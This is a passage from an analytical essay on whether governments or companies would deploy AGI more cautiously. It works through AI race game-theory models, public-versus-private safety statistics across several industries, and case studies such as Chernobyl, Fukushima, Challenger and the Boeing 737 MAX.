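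*first* = (1 − *S*) × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*

*second* = *S* × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D*

Suppose that *V* is 240 and *D* is 2,500, as for the state in the running example. Suppose also that *I* is 9 and that AGI deployed today would have a 90% chance of being safe. The state that deploys first expects 216 − 250 − 9, a loss of 43. The other state gets nothing if all goes well, so it expects a loss of 250. Each state therefore tries to deploy first, although both would do better if neither deployed.

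The expected harm of 250 appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out, and going first is better by 207. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the first state would expect to lose 2,293 and the second 2,500, still a difference of 207.

Tan compares two thresholds for the value of AGI. Above the lower one, a state prefers going first to going second. With these figures it is 10, however bad the catastrophe is. Above the higher one, a state expects to gain from deploying, and this threshold is 288. Between the two lies what Tan calls the suicide region, where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A catastrophe ten times as bad would raise the upper threshold to 2,788 and leave the lower one at 10, so the region grows with the harm. (Tan's printed proof subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but this conclusion still follows from his equations.)

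A state that bears more of the harm can even be in a greater hurry if it believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose each state trusts its own safety work but thinks its rival's AGI has only an 80% chance of being safe. Coming second now means an expected loss of 500, so going first is better by 457 instead of 207. Tan calls the extra 250 the "saviour premium". It equals the harm the developer would bear multiplied by the difference in safety. For a company that can lose only 10, the premium would be 1.

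Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow such a race. It might convince both states that AGI is more dangerous than they thought, but that would not change the comparison unless they also changed the rewards. Sharing the prize is one change that would work. In the example, a state would prefer to come second once second place received about 48% of the value.

### Which assumptions carry the result

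The harm cancels out only because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same risk, so holding back would not prevent it. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the less willing the state is to strike first.

Suppose instead that the rival might also hold back, and that neither state loses anything if neither deploys. With the original figures and no difference in safety, going first is the better choice if the state thinks the chance of its rival deploying is above 17%. If the catastrophe would be ten times as bad, that threshold rises to 92%. A larger harm therefore does deter a state that has some real doubt about whether its rival will deploy.

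Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include such doubts in a model of two states competing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Each state either races or pauses. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if a pausing state wins.

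In this model, when two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state does what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. The harm to the state in the running example is about ten times its gain, so it would pause in this model but deploy in Tan's game.

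The difference comes from what happens to a state that waits. In this model, pausing means developing with the greatest possible care, and a state that pauses against an equal rival still has an 18% chance of winning and making the outcome safe. If that chance were zero, the harm would not affect its choice against a racing rival, as in Tan's model. An 18% chance seems high if pausing means a complete halt, and more reasonable if it means a few months of extra tests. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Even so, in each of these models, a state's own losses restrain it only if it believes that waiting can change the outcome.

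### Would one Western project slow down?

A state with a secure lead has more reason to think it can safely wait. Tan expects that the leading state would go back to weighing the full risk if it could verify that its rival was far from deploying AGI. Much of the case for an allied project depends on this effect.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect that merging the Western laboratories would reduce racing between Western developers, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. They think the improvement could be small, because a government could slow separate companies through regulation and because competition sometimes improves safety. Competing companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research so that they seem responsible, and to make safer products if customers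 can tell the difference.

The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling Western computing power would speed up the project and could lengthen its lead. But China might pool its own resources in response, perhaps more efficiently, and it would have more reason to steal the project's models or to blockade Taiwan and cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy and less innovation could also slow the Western project. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that the race would intensify. They think a merger would probably do more harm than good, though mainly because it would concentrate power. They stress that they are very uncertain.

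Some argue that rivalry also creates a political problem that a longer lead over the rival would not solve. A government that founded a project to beat China would find it harder to pause because its leaders would have spent years telling voters that speed was vital. This would matter most in what they consider the crucial time, between AI that matches people and AI that far exceeds them. An alliance could then have time to test a system properly and still not use that time.

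Belfield and MacAskill both count on the allies' lead over China to leave time for tests. Belfield thinks the allies could also reassure China. An adversary that could not win the race would have to accept American dominance, reach an agreement or threaten retaliation. It would fear a surprise attack less if the project's leaders had to persuade several governments first. The project could also share edited risk assessments with the adversary without giving away technical secrets.

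This reassurance would work only if China believed the allies could restrain Washington, which is doubtful if Washington only has to consult them. If the project provoked China into closing the gap, being first might become worth 200 to the alliance as well, and the alliance's threshold would rise from 2.2% to 5.2%. That is more than four times its threshold without a race, but still below the 9.6% of a state racing alone, because the alliance bears more of the harm.

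Even a lasting lead can make the other side more dangerous. In Roussel and colleagues' model, suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both act alike, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. The leader pauses, but the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. The laggard stops racing only if a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Tan describes a similar danger at the end of a race, when a state sees its rival about to win and deploys an unsafe system in desperation, and the alliance's caution would not protect anyone from that.

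### A race that undermines itself

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main assumptions behind such proposals, which are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that these assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion.

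If both assumptions are true, a Chinese government would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyber weapons or conventional missiles before the project succeeded, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this risk only if China did not understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or China thought it could win. The first contradicts the assumptions, the second is unlikely for a project this size, and the third means a close race that the United States might lose.

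Katzke and Futerman argue that only very rapid improvement in AI could give a country a decisive advantage, because slow improvement would let other countries keep up. But they add that developers are most likely to lose control of a system when it is improving rapidly, and a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it. Even if the state kept control, whoever commanded the system could dominate domestic politics.

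Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Tan's game is also a trust dilemma if both states are free to hold back. With the figures above, a state that deploys while its rival waits expects to lose 43, but neither loses anything if both wait. The states need a way to check on each other, and Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI.

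That last claim is doubtful, since the same data centres can serve both purposes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that people often misjudge what it can do. They also doubt that a state would soon go to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, because policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack becomes more plausible if one side's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself. The threat of attack would then restrain a project least in its early years, when stopping would be easiest.

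A more basic difficulty is that a government may accept only half of the argument, which shows that a well-informed government should not race. Officials can easily imagine a rival with a decisive weapon because they have seen new weapons before, but they have never seen a state lose control of a weapon that could think for itself. A government that took only the danger from a rival seriously would race in the belief that it was being prudent.

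### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project offers evidence both for and against the idea that states in a race are cautious. In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer to work out how an atomic bomb might function. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel across the country to tell Arthur Compton, who led the bomb research at the time. Hans Bethe, also in the group, soon calculated that it would not happen.

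Compton wrote in his memoirs that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of an atomic bomb burning the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later objected that there had never been any such chance. If the figure is right, Compton's threshold was thousands of times lower than the 1.6% threshold of the state in the running example, even though he was working in the middle of a world war. Unlike the states in Tan's game, he was prepared to stop without knowing what Germany would do, even though any such danger would have applied to a German bomb too.

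But Compton told this story years later, and he never had to act on it. A few physicists did the calculation quickly, without delaying the work. Nobody had to choose between accepting a serious risk to the world and delaying by a year, which is the choice that matters for AI.

The check was also less thorough than the stakes warranted. Teller and two colleagues completed a fuller report in 1946, a year after the first test. They found that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the fire would not spread. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis. Before the test, only people inside the secret project could examine the reasoning. They were right about the atmosphere, but in 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react, so its yield was much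 greater than they expected.

The Manhattan Project began mainly to get the bomb before Germany did. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were nowhere near building one, but the project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left Los Alamos at the end of the year, the only scientist known to have resigned on moral grounds.

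Oppenheimer later testified that his laboratory had never worked harder to save time than between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the bombing of Hiroshima. President Truman wanted the result of the first test in time for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. The scientists tested the bomb on 16 July, the day before the conference began. The Army had prepared to evacuate people living nearby if necessary, but it did not warn them, and fallout drifted over their farms.

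By then the US government had other reasons to hurry. The war against Japan was killing thousands of people every week, and some officials wanted a stronger position against the Soviet Union. The Manhattan Project had also cost about $2 billion, and Congress would eventually ask what the money had bought. Secrecy made it harder to object. Belfield notes that the government hid part of the funding from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress, and that the public never debated the race, the test or the use of the bomb.

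This supports Hadshar and Davidson's worry about pausing, because the work sped up after the original rival dropped out. The support is limited, because a peacetime AI project would have no war to end, and a government with no one dying at the front might find it easier to wait. The case also shows that a state can keep racing after its rival has stopped. By 1942, the German army had given up on building a bomb for use in the war, more than two years before the Americans found out.

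### National and commercial rivalry

Companies race each other too, so moving AI from companies to states might replace one kind of rivalry with another. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know nothing about capability, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 would cut safety as much as two states with an enmity of 1. If the companies' enmity were 0.6, they would cut safety more than the states.

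Rivalry between states is probably more hostile than rivalry between companies. A company that loses can sell itself, copy the winner's product or move into another business, and its staff can find other jobs. A government that believes the winner will dominate the world militarily sees no such alternatives. A court or regulator can also make all the companies in one country wait at once, so none falls behind by testing longer, but no authority can do that to the United States and China. National rivalry therefore creates the most urgency when two states are nearly equal, expect a decisive military advantage and cannot check on each other.

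Commercial rivalry creates more urgency than rivalry between states when the next system will bring in customers but not change the balance of power. Companies may then compete over each launch, with investors watching, while governments have little reason to care whether a model comes out in March or June. A start-up that is running out of money may feel more pressure than any state. In the running example, a 40% danger of going under raised the company's threshold from 50% to 90%, far above the racing state's 9.6%. But the $3 trillion company that would bear 30% of the damage had a threshold of 0.17%, and a state that took it over and entered a race would accept almost 60 times as much risk.

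American companies already feel some of the rivalry with China, because they have Chinese competitors and their own government wants to stay ahead. A government takeover could make that rivalry worse, because a laboratory that belongs to the American state looks more threatening than a company that sells software to office workers. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American national project to get there first could start a race.

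## What statistics show about public and private operators

Governments and companies often run the same kind of plant under the same safety laws, so researchers can compare their records. Researchers cannot yet do this for AI, because companies have released all of the leading systems. But records from other industries can show whether public operators handle ordinary dangers more carefully than private ones, and whether officials act when their own voters are harmed.

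### Power plants, hospitals and waterworks

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares how well public and private operators in the United States obeyed two federal laws. For the Clean Air Act, it covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it covers 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 89% of the utilities.

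The statistical model accounted for state, year, the operator's size, past violations, earlier enforcement and the income of the surrounding county. Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to be violating the Clean Air Act. They were about 20% more likely to be high-priority violators, meaning their breaches were serious and often persistent. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations, such as too much of a contaminant in the water, and 29% more monitoring violations, such as a missed test. These differences are small in absolute terms. The average utility had only 0.15 health violations a year, and public ownership added about one a year for every 50 utilities.

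Regulators also seemed more lenient with public operators, though the evidence is weaker. Public plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act were about 20% less likely than private ones to receive a financial penalty, but almost as likely to receive some kind of sanction. The 3% gap in formal action between public and private water utilities could be due to chance.

The study's main weakness is that ownership was not assigned at random. A city may own a waterworks that no company wanted, or a hospital that treats patients who cannot pay, and the study controls only roughly for such differences. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded from an earlier study of water utilities that ownership made little difference, though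 Konisky and Teodoro argue that its results broadly agree with theirs. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against drawing simple conclusions.

### Why regulators have less hold over public bodies

Konisky and Teodoro think public bodies find it harder than companies to obey the law and have less to lose by breaking it. A private company can usually charge its customers for new equipment, while the manager of a city waterworks has to persuade politicians to raise water bills or taxes. A regulator can threaten to close a company but can't realistically close the US Navy, and a fine on a city hurts the people the regulator exists to protect. Public bodies also have political allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico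 Dam, Congress granted it an exemption.

A small difference in enforcement can change what an operator does. Suppose the law requires new equipment that costs $1 million, and the fine for operating without it is $3 million. A company with a 40% chance of being fined faces an expected fine of $1.2 million, so it buys the equipment. If the regulator is 20% less likely to fine a public body, that body's chance of a fine is 32% and its expected fine is $960,000, so a manager who considered only the money would break the law.

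Most public operators in the study were cities, counties and other local bodies that answered to state and federal regulators. Federal agencies owned only 15 of the power plants. A national AI project would have no higher government above it, so a regulator would probably have even less power over it. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal recognised this problem in 1977 and suggested that people who want more regulation may have to leave daily management in private hands. For AI, the same reasoning favours licensing companies over running a government laboratory, provided the licensing officials are not also in a hurry.

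The drinking water results bear most directly on the third premise, that the officials who decide act on the harm. Air pollution drifts elsewhere, but most people who drink a city's water also vote there. If officials acted on harm to their own voters, public utilities should have had fewer health violations than private ones. They had more. One possible reason is that voters see their water bills regularly but seldom hear about a missed test, which gives officials a stronger reason to keep bills low than to prevent violations. The results are only moderate evidence against the premise, because health violations also depend on the quality of the river or well, which managers cannot control, and the gap was widest for monitoring violations, which do no direct harm.

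### Nuclear plants and the profit motive

From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Regulated utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) found that safety improved at these reactors, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect it to save money. She compared changes at these reactors with changes at the rest over the same years, to exclude improvements that occurred across the whole industry.

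Hausman's thesis, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), contains an earlier version of the study. It estimates that unplanned power changes fell by 17%, fires by 46%, serious enforcement actions by 35% and workers' average radiation exposure by 18%. The estimates for fires and other unsafe events are imprecise because such events are rare.

Her explanation is that accidents cost the new owners more. A 1,000-megawatt reactor can produce 24,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a day. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, the owner loses $9.6 million in sales during a ten-day shutdown and saves little on fuel. The old utilities may have been able to pass some of that loss on to customers, but the new owners could not.

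Lei and Tsai (2019) later corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns (*Market deregulation and nuclear safety*). The effect was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a *Comment* on their paper the same year. The sales also came with mergers, so some of the improvement may have come from larger and more experienced operators. Davis and Wolfram report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that three companies came to control more than a third of American nuclear capacity.

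The study compares two kinds of private owner, because investor-owned utilities kept the reactors that did not change hands, so it does not test whether companies are safer than governments. But it suggests that a stronger profit motive need not make routine safety worse if accidents interrupt profits. Hausman says her explanation depends on a strong regulator that can shut down unsafe plants.

### British railways before and after privatisation

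Britain's railways are a better test of public against private ownership, because the government began privatising the state operator, British Rail, in 1994. In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007), Andrew Evans, a professor of transport risk at Imperial College London, compared accidents before that date with accidents from then until 2003. His OECD report, *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), gives his main figures.

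British Rail had 71 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns in 27 years, or 2.6 a year, while the private railway had 9 in ten years. At British Rail's average rate, the private railway would have had 26. This simple comparison makes privatisation look like a great success, with about two-thirds fewer accidents.

But the number of these accidents per train-kilometre was already falling by 5% a year under British Rail. If that trend had continued, there would have been 10.8 accidents in the ten years after privatisation. About nine-tenths of the apparent improvement therefore came from a trend that began under public ownership. The table gives the same comparison for four kinds of accident, with averages calculated from Evans's totals.

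| Accidents after privatisation | At British Rail's yearly average | On British Rail's trend | Actual | Standard error of the gap between trend and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal collisions, derailments and overruns | 26 | 10.8 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a person struck by a train | 577 | 319 | 209 | 26 |
| Fatal collisions with road vehicles | 52 | 43.5 | 28 | 11.4 |
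| All significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal (includes metros) | 2,044 | 1,146 | 915 | 55 |

The standard error measures the uncertainty in the gap, and a gap smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. All four actual numbers are below the trend, and two are further below it than chance would explain. This is good evidence that privatisation did not make routine safety much worse.

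The evidence on the most serious accidents is weaker. Evans's test would have detected a clear deterioration only if the private railway had had about 21 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns, instead of 9. The result also depends on how quickly safety was improving under British Rail. If the true rate was 7% a year, which is within the margin of error, the expected number of these accidents falls to roughly 7, and the private railway looks slightly worse than the public one.

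Deaths are even harder to interpret. These nine accidents killed 59 people, compared with the 39.6 deaths implied by the trend. A single collision, at Ladbroke Grove in 1999, killed 31 of them. Without it there would have been 28 deaths, well below the trend, so that one accident determines whether the private railway looks deadlier or safer than British Rail. The journalist Christian Wolmar argues that the collision would not have happened under British Rail. Evans finds this plausible but replies that other accidents, which nobody can count, might have happened instead.

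The government's railway inspectorate also grew, from about 35 staff in the 1980s to about 70 by the time of privatisation, partly in preparation for it. Tighter supervision may have prevented accidents that the change of owner would otherwise have caused.

Newer equipment can also affect the comparison. Japan privatised its national railway in 1987, and Evans found that train accidents afterwards stayed slightly below their earlier downward trend. But between 1971 and 2006, high-speed lines, which have very few accidents, grew from 5% to 18% of train traffic. If those lines had no accidents, this shift alone would have cut the overall accident rate by about 14%. Evans repeated the analysis without the high-speed lines and reached the same conclusion.

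### Chinese coal mines

In Chinese coal mining, the state has the better safety record. In the early 2000s, official death rates per tonne of coal were several times higher in small township and village mines than in large state mines. *Media summary coal mine disasters in China*, from the CECC, a US government commission that monitors China, reports that most observers thought most deadly accidents happened in small village and private mines. The share of China's coal produced by township and village enterprises rose from 17% in 1979 to 46% in 1997, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China’s Coal Mining Industry*.

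Mine size could explain much of this difference. Suppose large mines have 1 death per million tonnes and small mines have 6, whoever owns them. If the state digs 90% of its coal in large mines and private owners dig 90% of theirs in small ones, state mines average 1.5 deaths per million tonnes and private mines average 5.5. State mines look almost four times as safe, although ownership has no effect.

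Differences in mine size can even hide a greater danger in state mines. If state mines were 50% more dangerous than private mines of the same size, the state figure would be 2.25, still less than half the private figure. A fair comparison would need death rates for state and private mines of similar size and age.

Deaths per tonne can mislead too, because a mine with little machinery needs more workers to dig each tonne. In 2010 China's coal mines had about 15 times as many deaths per million tonnes as American mines, but only about 1.15 times as many per hour worked. (An explosion that killed 29 of the 48 American coal miners who died that year also narrowed the gap.)

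The small mines are also hard to compare with Western companies. Many township and village mines formally belonged to local communities, even when private individuals ran them. The Jamestown Foundation lists the lack of legal protection for private investment among the main causes of accidents. An owner who may lose a mine at any time has little reason to buy ventilation equipment that lasts 20 years.

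Official policy seems to have saved many lives in mines of all kinds. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, concludes that safety has improved enormously since 2003, even allowing for doubts about the official figures. Wright partly credits economic development and changes in the labour market, but considers the state's commitment central to how fast safety improved. China Labour Bulletin, in *China’s annual coal mine death toll falls below 1,000*, accepts that the 2009 restructuring of mines in Shanxi province reduced deaths there, but attributes the later fall in the national total to lower production.

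Two other studies suggest that officials' incentives affect whether they act on such harm. Li and Taylor's *Regulating Death in China's Free Market* describes incentives that led officials to neglect miners' safety despite many orders from the central government. Shi and Xi's *Race to Safety* found that coal deaths in a city tend to rise and fall with those in other cities in the same province, but not with those in cities across the provincial border. It argues that officials tend to make similar efforts when their superiors judge them by the same standards. This supports a weaker version of the third premise, in which officials reduce harm when their own careers depend on it. For AI, a minister's superiors would have to judge the minister by a disaster that had not yet happened, which is much harder than counting mining deaths.

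### Airlines and other industries

Most of the relevant research on airline safety concerns deregulation rather than ownership, even though governments and private investors have both owned airlines that fly the same aircraft. A 2006 review by Rune Elvik covered 25 studies of deregulation and transport safety, ten of them on aviation. The OECD notes that the airline studies all come from the United States, where private airlines gained more freedom over fares and routes but did not change owners. The studies found no harm to safety. A comparison of state and private airlines around the world would have to allow for the age of their aircraft and the quality of air traffic control in their home countries.

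Evidence on ownership is scarce in other industries too. In 2007 Matt Egan and colleagues searched for studies of how privatisation affected health and safety in rich countries since 1945. Only 11 of 13,532 possible studies met their standards. These gave no robust evidence that privatisation increased injuries to workers or customers, though the best of them found more stress-related illness after a company cut jobs.

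The money available for safety may matter more than the type of owner. American railroads were private throughout the 1960s. According to Ian Savage, they spent too little on their track when they ran short of money, and derailments caused by broken rails rose sharply. Safety improved after their finances recovered and regulators gained stronger powers. A city waterworks that cannot raise its prices has a similar problem. A well-funded AI project would avoid it whether a state or a company ran the project.

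### From routine failures to disasters

These studies measure frequent, modest failures, while the argument about AI concerns rare and very large ones. Such data could fail to show even a huge difference in the risk of disaster. Suppose companies and governments each run 50 reactors for ten years, and the yearly chance of a meltdown is 1 in 1,000 at each company reactor and 1 in 100,000 at each government one. There is a 60% chance that no reactor melts down, in which case both groups would have the same safety record even though the company reactors are 100 times as likely to melt down.

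Researchers therefore use smaller failures as a substitute, assuming that operators with fewer of them are also less likely to have a disaster. That is reasonable when the same precaution prevents both. But a private owner has a much stronger reason to prevent small failures than to prevent a disaster. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost $100 billion, and its owner is worth $5 billion. The public's expected loss is $10 million a year, but the owner's is $500,000, because it can't lose more than it is worth. The ten-day shutdown described above would cost the owner about 19 times that $500,000. A company could therefore have an excellent record on shutdowns and still refuse to pay for a precaution that only helps in a disaster.

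Chinese mining gives a different reason for doubt, because the state had the better average safety record but also some of the worst disasters. An explosion at the state-owned Chenjiashan mine killed 166 people in November 2004, and one at Sunjiawan, another state mine, killed 214 less than three months later. Large mines may have fewer deaths per tonne, but they also have more people underground when something goes wrong.

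Routine records also depend on what operators report. French nuclear operators report about 12,000 events a year, according to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, and 600 to 800 of these count as significant for safety. An operator that reports everything can look more dangerous than one that hides its mistakes. This matters especially for a secret AI project, which might appear safe only because outsiders never learned of its failures.

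A few disasters also cause most of the damage. In nuclear power, three accidents account for most of the estimated cost of failures. A state ran the plant at Chernobyl, and private companies ran Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Three accidents, in different countries and with different reactors, are far too few to show whether states or companies are safer operators.

The statistics are least informative about the decision to start using something new. None of the studies measured how long an owner tested a new system before first using it, and nearly all the operators were running established technology under rules that already defined an acceptable level of pollution or a safe signal. For AI, the studies are better evidence about everyday failures, such as poor data protection or missed safety checks. They give no reason to expect fewer of these failures from a government laboratory than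 from a regulated company, and Konisky and Teodoro's results give some reason to expect more from the government laboratory.

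## Public and private failures and successes compared case by case

Major disasters are too rare to compare statistically, but official inquiries have examined some of them closely. These inquiries can show who was harmed, who knew of the danger, where the pressure to move quickly came from, and who could have intervened.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Radiation sickness killed 28 workers and firefighters within months, and the government evacuated more than 100,000 people that year. Fallout reached much of Europe, but most of the harm fell on Soviet citizens.

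At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed the operators for breaking rules. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised account by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, puts more weight on the reactor's design. Control rods slow a nuclear reaction when they drop into the core. At Chernobyl, each rod had a length of graphite attached below it. If the rods were fully raised when the operators shut the reactor down, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. That water had been absorbing neutrons, so an emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction. The advisers think this probably contributed decisively to the explosion, though nobody knows for certain.

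The flaw had come to light in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants with such reactors about it and promised to change the design, but he never did, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended. Apparently many people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. Chernobyl's operators also did not know what had caused an accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad in 1975. They made serious mistakes of their own when they began the test at well under a third of the planned power and changed the procedure as they went along.

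The Chernobyl plant had production goals to meet, and the IAEA found that the Soviet regulator was neither independent nor strong enough to resist them. According to a Soviet commission's report, which the IAEA reprinted, planners in the 1960s compared three types of reactor for the plant and rated the one eventually built worst on engineering and economic grounds. The ministries chose it because the equipment was easier to get.

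After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union fitted better control rods, cut their insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and added a faster emergency system. Officials had thought some of these changes necessary before the accident. The Soviet state bore most of the harm from a flaw that its engineers had known about for three years and could have fixed. This is strong evidence against the third premise, at least for a state with no free press or independent regulator.

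On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, a private utility called the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared it for waves of about 6 metres. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers had calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Managers asked for further study instead of building defences, and they gave the regulator the figure only four days before the tsunami.

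The disaster drove more than 150,000 people from their homes. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation, clean-up and dismantling the reactors would cost ¥21.5 trillion, or about $190 billion. TEPCO had been worth about ¥3.4 trillion on the stock market, so its owners could lose at most 16% of that cost. Suppose a ¥50 billion sea wall would certainly have worked. Building it would have been worth the money for Japan as a whole if the chance of such a tsunami during the plant's remaining life was above 0.23%, but for TEPCO's owners only if it was above 1.5%. The first premise fits this case well. The government had to lend TEPCO the money for compensation, and in 2012 it took a majority stake in the company.

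The regulator could have ordered better defences. It belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a commission appointed by Japan's parliament described the regulator's relationship with TEPCO as regulatory capture, meaning that it served the industry it was supposed to control (Nuclear Engineering International). The commission concluded that people "could and should have" foreseen and prevented the accident (Banks, *The Fukushima accident*). It blamed the government and the regulators as well as the company, and it thought the way these bodies were organised mattered more than any individual's incompetence (reprinted in beSpacific's *Report*).

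Tohoku Electric, another private utility under the same regulator, did much better. It had built its Onagawa plant nearly 15 metres above the sea after one of its engineers argued for the extra height. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres, but its reactors shut down safely.

### Challenger and the 737 MAX

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape from a booster rocket. NASA, the US space agency, ran the shuttle, and a private contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the boosters.

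The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice, and one reportedly said he was appalled by it. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately. One asked the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and the company then recommended launching. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers, at Marshall's urging, to please a major customer.

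The senior officials who gave the final approval had not heard about the objection. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known. Marshall had also formally blocked launches in 1985 because of damage to the seals, then waived the block for six flights in a row. The senior officials did not know about the block or the waivers. Even officials who gave full weight to the national loss could not have acted on a danger that their subordinates kept from them.

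The pressure for speed came largely from NASA's promises to Congress and its customers that the shuttle would make space flight routine and economical. The agency aimed for 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights in 1985 had already strained its staff. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* quotes the Presidential Commission's view that relying on one launcher had put the agency under "relentless pressure" to fly more often. Safety staff might have resisted, but nobody invited them to the discussion with Thiokol. At two of NASA's centres, they reported to the managers whose work they checked. The agency's chief engineer was responsible for safety, but the commission found that, of his staff of 20, one spent a quarter of his time on shuttle reliability and another spent a tenth.

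Boeing, a private company, built the 737 MAX, and the government regulated it. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, software pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had not told pilots about the software before the first crash. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a reason to make the new model seem like the old one.

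The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by engineers, a lack of openness by managers and regulatory capture of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft had met the rules. According to AirInsight's summary (2020), the report found that Boeing dismissed or failed to deal properly with safety concerns from its own staff. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that Boeing employees did some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

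After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. China's regulator grounded the plane the day after the second crash. The FAA did so two days later, when most of the world had already grounded it.

The first premise explains little here, because the crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion. At $10 million per death, the value of the lives lost was about $3.5 billion, although airlines also lost money while the aircraft stood idle. A company that expected to lose $20 billion should have been extremely careful. Boeing's managers either misjudged the probability of a crash or did not feel the company's loss as their own. The chief executive lost his job, but he left with benefits worth about $62 million. The third premise, that the people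 who decide act on the harm, can fail at a company as well as in a government.

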